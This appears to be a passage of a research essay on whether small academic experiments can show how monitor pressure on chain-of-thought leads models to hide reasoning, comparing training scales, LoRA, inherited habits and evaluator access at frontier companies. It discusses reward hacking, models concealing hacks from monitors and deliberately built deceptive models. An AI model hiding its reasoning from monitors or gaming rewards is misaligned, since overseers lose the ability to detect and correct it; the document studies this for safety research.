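Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* gives two main reasons to study large models: some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. A researcher with only a small model might therefore be unable to study either the behaviour or the methods. According to *The Checklist*, an essay on what succeeding at AI safety would involve, Anthropic's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". A shortage of computing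 power or a failed pretraining run would threaten that access.

In February 2026, Anthropic used a version of this argument to justify changing its scaling policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of stronger models. Anthropic wrote that if one company paused while careless competitors continued, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, because the risk depends on what all frontier developers do.

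A critic's list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a blunter version of the research argument, Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". This goes further than the research argument supports, since a researcher who needs a capable model doesn't need the most capable one. A forum reply to *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recounts an employee's explanation that Anthropic wanted to be near the front, so that its experiments would be relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed up the race. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also accepts that a company can set a good example from second or joint first place. His point is about influencing competitors and doesn't settle how capable a model the experiments need.

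The case for small, open experiments starts from the lack of settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, which Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Readers don't need the same trust in an experiment that other researchers can repeat and alter. For example, Schulz and colleagues released their code, configurations and results, so a critic who suspects that one of their hiding schemes was badly chosen can try another.

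Research on monitor pressure partly supports each side. OpenAI needed a frontier model to learn which hacks such a model would find on its own. Academics reproduced the hiding with small models, in repeated runs and on tasks that others can inspect. But no result from a small model would have led them to expect that reinforcement learning would increase Astra's control over its reasoning.

### What a positive or negative result shows

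If a small model learns to hide its reasoning, then ordinary training methods can produce hiding. That remains true even if larger models hide their reasoning more or less often. A small model may also fail to learn hiding for reasons that might not apply to a frontier run, such as too little ability, too little training or a badly designed task.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described the same difficulty in 2023, while trying to build a deceptive model that standard safety training would not correct. His colleague Jared Kaplan suggested that training might remove the deception because deception is inefficient. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that Hubinger replied, "you don't know if you just didn't try hard enough to get deception".

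An example with invented probabilities shows how uneven the evidence can be. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain penalty would cause hiding in a frontier run, and tests that penalty on a small model. In the first column, the small model has to find the hack itself. In the second, the researcher shows it the hack, which makes the small model more likely to hide its reasoning whether or not the frontier model would.

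| | Model finds the hack | Researcher supplies the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hiding if the frontier run would produce it | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of hiding if the frontier run would not | 5% | 40% |
| Researcher's estimate after seeing hiding | 86% | 60% |
| Researcher's estimate after seeing none | 42% | 40% |

If the model finds the hack and hides it, the estimate rises from 50% to 86%. If it doesn't hide the hack, the estimate falls by only 8 points, because small models usually fail in either case. Supplying the hack produces more positive results but makes each one weaker evidence about the frontier. Both columns establish equally well that the mechanism exists.

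Repeating an experiment that found no hidden reasoning reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. If three runs show no hiding, the true rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level, and if ten runs show none, it could be as high as 26%. Even a hundred runs would provide evidence only about the model and settings tested. For example, when Schulz and colleagues rewarded only final answers, a 35-billion-parameter model failed to learn hidden calculation, but a 397-billion-parameter model learned it with the same number of training steps.

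Some failures to hide reasoning should carry over to larger models better than others. If a small model reasons openly because doing so doesn't reduce its reward, a larger model in the same environment has no more incentive to hide its reasoning. But if the small model tries to hide its reasoning and loses track of its calculation, a larger one may succeed. A negative result is therefore much more useful when the researcher also reports how much reward hiding would have earned and whether the model ever attempted it.

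### Comparing amounts of training

A frontier run involves far more reinforcement learning than an academic can afford, but an accident may affect only a small part of it. Redwood Research made a rough estimate of that part in its review of OpenAI's accidental grading. The reviewer guessed that the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. The misdirected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, and OpenAI's comparison of graders could have missed an effect on up to about 1% of its scores:

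10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

This is an upper limit if the guess of ten trillion is right. To be cautious, the reviewer also assumed that the 1.5% applied to all of the model's reinforcement learning, and that any score changed by seeing the reasoning went from the maximum to the minimum. The reviewer thinks an effect on about 0.1% of scores is still reasonably likely, which would reduce the affected amount to 0.15 billion tokens.

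Neither Redwood nor Yan and Hewitt compared this estimate with an academic run, but their figures allow a rough comparison. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the coding runs lasted 800 steps, with a batch size of 16, groups of 8 attempts at each prompt, and a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. If the batch size counts prompts, the most that one run could contain is:

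16 × 8 × 800 × 8,192 = about 0.84 billion tokens

Yan and Hewitt do not specify whether the 16 counts prompts or attempts. If it counts attempts, each step covers only two prompts and the maximum falls to about 0.10 billion tokens. The model would have seen each of the 1,536 training prompts about eight times if the 16 counts prompts, and about once if it counts attempts. Both are plausible, so the size of the dataset does not settle the question.

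| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Redwood's guess for the whole frontier run | 10,000 billion |
| Trajectories scored by the misdirected grader | 150 billion |
| Scores changed by the reasoning, if 1% | 1.5 billion |
| Scores changed by the reasoning, if 0.1% | 0.15 billion |
| Academic run, if the 16 counts prompts | At most 0.84 billion |
| Academic run, if the 16 counts attempts | At most 0.10 billion |

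The academic maximums assume that every attempt reached the length limit. If attempts averaged 1,000 tokens, the larger figure would fall from 0.84 billion to about 0.10 billion. Yan and Hewitt did not grade the reasoning, so this report uses their run only to show how large a run academics can do. In a run of this size, a penalty on the reasoning could apply to every attempt.

On these figures, an academic could apply a strong penalty to between a few per cent and 100% as much text as OpenAI's accident affected, or to more if the accident changed few scores. No small experiment comes close to the scale of a company deliberately grading every chain of thought, since ten trillion tokens is about 12,000 times the largest academic figure in the table.

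### Whether weak pressure adds up

The comparison assumes, as Redwood states explicitly, that weak pressure over many attempts has the same effect as strong pressure over few. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward (measured by standard deviation), the reviewer expects training on 10,000 attempts to change the reasoning about as much as training on one attempt where it accounts for all the variation. This follows from the simplest form of reinforcement learning with very small updates, where each attempt changes the parameters in proportion to its reward and the changes add up. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but expects frontier training teams to know much more.

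Even if the pushes add up, noise also affects the result. Suppose a long run has 1,000,000 attempts that each push the model towards hiding by 0.01, and a short run has 10,000 attempts that each push it by 1. The total push is 10,000 in both. If each attempt also pushes the model by about 1 in a random direction, the net random push will typically be about 1,000 in the long run and 100 in the short one. The long run still moves the model towards hiding, but less reliably.

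A steady push towards openness could cancel weak pressure to hide reasoning. If writing out a plan helps the model succeed, and this adds a push of 0.02 towards openness on every attempt, the long run with weak pressure will move towards openness while the short run with strong pressure still moves strongly towards hiding. A small experiment with a strong penalty would then exaggerate the danger of an accidental penalty diluted over a long run. Researchers could test this cheaply by training the same small model with the full penalty on 1% of attempts and with 1% of the penalty on all of them, and comparing both with a shorter run under the full penalty.

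Trajectories may also be a better unit of comparison than tokens. Redwood's assumption is about trajectories, and each one usually earns a single reward, however long it is. If a frontier trajectory averages 50,000 tokens (an invented figure), 1.5 billion affected tokens come from only 30,000 trajectories. The academic run contains 102,400 trajectories if its batch size counts prompts. It could therefore have applied more pressure than the accident did, measured by the number of rewards. But a more capable model might learn more from each reward, so equal numbers would not guarantee equal effects.

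### Finding hacks and finishing long tasks

Academics can concentrate pressure on a small number of attempts, but they can't produce rare discoveries that way. Suppose a model tries a particular hack once in a million attempts. A run of 102,400 attempts has about a 10% chance of containing it. A frontier run that uses its ten trillion tokens on attempts averaging 10,000 tokens each contains a billion attempts, so the hack would appear about 1,000 times.

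Small studies usually avoid this problem by making the hack easy to find. Yan and Hewitt set the word limit in their length task so that about 10% of the untrained model's responses already exceeded it. A group of eight attempts then had a 57% chance of including at least one that broke the limit and earned the faulty reward, so the model could start learning from the hack almost immediately. On the judging task, they chose a bias towards Gemini because none of their three models already scored close to the biased target, so training had to create the preference.

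When researchers supply the hack, they can study what happens next, including whether the model hides the hack, but not how often a model would find it during training. Supplying the hack can also affect the reasoning they want to measure. Anwar and colleagues first trained their Python models on examples that exploited the tests, and any reasoning in such examples could teach a model how openly to discuss a hack before the penalty begins. A control run that starts from the same examples but has no penalty can separate the effect of the examples from that of the penalty.

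Task length is harder to imitate in small experiments. An attempt of at most 8,192 tokens has room for a short program, but frontier agents now complete software tasks that take people a day or more. Hiding may be harder on such tasks because the agent needs its notes to remember a plan, and each note gives a monitor another chance to notice the plan. Learning to hide may also take longer, because a single score at the end barely indicates which of many thousands of words mattered. But long tasks can also help a model hide, because a monitor must find a brief hint in far more ordinary work.

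Outsiders can study some of this without training a model. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks after OpenAI provided access to the model's raw chain of thought. Such tests can show how openly a finished model reasons on longer work, but not whether a penalty would have changed its reasoning.

### Training part of a model

Academics also save money by training fewer parameters. Yan and Hewitt used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Instead of altering every number in a large matrix W, it learns two narrow matrices, A and B, and adds their product:

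new matrix = W + B × A

The length of each matrix's narrow side is called the rank, which was 32 in this study. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 262,144, or one sixty-fourth as many.

This might preserve more of the original model's habits, including its openness, in which case small studies would underestimate hiding. But a reward carries very little information, perhaps a single pass or fail for an attempt thousands of tokens long, so a small adapter may be able to store everything a short run can teach. Leaving a topic out of the reasoning also seems simple enough for an adapter to learn. Yan and Hewitt's models changed their behaviour almost completely on two of the three tasks.

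No study described so far compared LoRA with full training under the same monitor penalty. That comparison would be affordable on a 4-billion-parameter model and would show whether the choice of training method affects the results at that size. It would be weaker evidence about a long frontier run, where the model has far more to learn and might need more capacity than an adapter has.

### Habits inherited from earlier models

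Developers usually fine-tune a model on written examples before reinforcement learning, and some of these may come from the company's earlier models. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI sometimes uses examples from its earlier models. A new model could inherit from them a habit of leaving things out of its reasoning, even if no grader ever penalised its own chain of thought. Fixing the original grading error would not remove the habit, and the company might find it very hard to trace the effects through several generations of models.

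A reader of Redwood's review suggested that the examples could do harm even if they came from a model with perfectly readable reasoning. Fine-tuning on tidy chains of thought might teach a model to make its reasoning look presentable, which might make it less likely to write down a troubling thought. The reader was unsure how much this mattered, because a model without such examples might instead copy the polished style of ordinary chatbot answers.

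Redwood thinks it is very plausible that inherited habits and spillover from training on outputs have a larger effect on monitorability than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. If so, academics who study only the grading error will miss the larger effects.

An experiment with Gemini also suggests that fine-tuning deserves more attention. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual mixture of examples. It then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through the remaining training stages, including reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. In one test, the model had to improve an algorithm without editing the script that timed the result, and a rater checked whether it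 cheated. The team also ran both kinds of model on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and had automatic raters examine their thoughts and responses.

The researchers were surprised by how similar the fine-tuned and production models' results were across the tests. They concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They did not extend this conclusion to other model families and warned that it may change in later versions.

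If the same is true of readable reasoning, much of what academics want to explain happens before their experiments begin. A researcher who downloads GPT-OSS-120B starts with reasoning habits from OpenAI's training, which the researcher cannot repeat. Differences in this earlier training may partly explain Yan and Hewitt's coding results, in which the two GPT-OSS models were easier to monitor than Nemotron, though their runs varied so much that chance could explain some of the gap.

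Reinforcement learning could still matter for hiding reasoning, despite the Gemini result. The team did not test monitor pressure, and the production models had presumably undergone little of it. The comparison also can't rule out an indirect effect. If the fine-tuning examples included outputs from earlier Gemini models, the new model could have inherited the effects of those models' reinforcement learning without undergoing any itself.

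The inheritance of hidden reasoning from one model to another is one of the easier frontier problems to reproduce in small models. A researcher could train a small model under monitor pressure, collect its reasoning on unrelated tasks, and fine-tune a fresh model on that reasoning. The researcher would then fine-tune a second fresh model on reasoning from an otherwise identical model trained without the monitor penalty. If only the first fresh model hid its hacks, it must have learned the habit from the examples. The experiment would not show how much of the habit survives training on a company's actual mixture of data, which outsiders do not know.

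Companies disclose little that would help determine whether small-scale results carry over to frontier training. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI had named only broad sources such as public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Redwood calls the undisclosed scale of OpenAI's reinforcement learning the most important fact missing from the company's account of its accident. Academics can only reproduce training conditions they know about, so they can't check whether an unknown one would change their results.

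### Renting larger models

Researchers can now train a very large model without their own data centre. Schulz and colleagues, who worked outside the frontier companies, used a rented service called Tinker for their reinforcement learning, including the run on a 397-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned models with up to 975 billion parameters. Yan and Hewitt used the same service at Columbia University.

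Renting makes the gap in parameters much smaller but leaves the other gaps. The 397-billion-parameter run was short and its task was simple. A longer run on realistic tasks would cost more and would still start from a model someone else had fine-tuned. Renting also means that anyone who wants to reproduce the results exactly must use the same company's service. Yan and Hewitt acknowledge this, though they have no reason to think their results are specific to Tinker.

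A large rented model may be most useful for checking a negative result from a small one. If a 4-billion-parameter model never learns to hide its reasoning under a certain penalty, and a 400-billion-parameter model doesn't either, lack of ability becomes a less likely explanation. If the larger model does learn to hide it, researchers can test sizes in between to find roughly where the behavior changes.

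### Publishing how much pressure causes hiding

Frontier companies could answer some questions without giving outsiders access. For example, they could run dose-response experiments, which vary the amount of pressure and measure how much the reasoning changes. OpenAI did this in its deliberate grading experiments, and compared them with its accidental grading without revealing the size of its training runs.

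Redwood wants OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to those that worry safety researchers, such as whether a model occasionally mentions a misaligned goal. Redwood also suggests that OpenAI report the relative change in reward, which would let academics apply the same pressure to a small model and see whether the effect matches.

Companies could protect much of the information they consider sensitive by reporting ratios instead of raw numbers. For instance, OpenAI could report that hiding first appeared at five times the accident's dose, without revealing how many tokens either involved. Outsiders would still have to trust that the company had chosen its experiments fairly and published any unfavourable results.

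### Evaluators inside the companies

Putting outsiders inside a company reduces the need for that trust. An early version began in February 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements that also cover training.

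Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its conclusions without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the access covers training and safeguards but generally excludes model architecture, because the evaluators may also work for competitors. Anthropic says it will try to share architectural details when they matter enough. These details could matter a great deal to monitorability if a future Claude model did more of its computation between written tokens.

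METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's arrangement, announced on 16 November, divides evaluation work among four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can sample from the run's checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and read training attempts and monitoring records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) gives these terms and those for Apollo Research, whose team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. Two of the claims Apollo will assess bear directly on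 hidden reasoning: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and that a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such subversion.

Critics object that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. For research on hidden reasoning, access to training records probably matters more than access to Slack, although asking an employee might be the quickest way to learn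 about an undocumented grading error.

A more serious limitation is that the announced work is mainly observational. With checkpoints and training attempts, METR could track monitorability through a frontier run and see whether it fell when the model discovered a hack. If some environments had exposed the reasoning to a grader, METR could compare them with the rest. But the environments would also differ in other ways, the same problem that makes the accidents hard to interpret.

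To establish cause, an evaluator would have to continue training two copies of one checkpoint, penalising the reasoning of only one. Both copies would share the frontier model's size, inherited habits and previous training, so even a short continuation would avoid several of the gaps in academic work. OpenAI's terms for METR mention searches, analyses and experiments to elicit behaviour, but no training of this kind. METR has asked for more access, proposing in October that independent experimenters should ideally have the code and infrastructure, including training code, that an employee studying similar questions would have (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

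The amount of material is another obstacle. Three outside researchers who investigated a security incident at OpenAI in the summer had six days on site and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. A frontier run could produce far more text, and an unreliable reader would probably miss a hidden motive in it.

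The furthest-reaching proposal would open these experiments to everyone. Under *Plan A*, a set of recommendations from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree to regulate frontier development together. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that anyone could then see roughly whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code, and run any experiment one can run. An academic could repeat OpenAI's penalty experiment on a current frontier model, with as many control runs as the available computers allowed.
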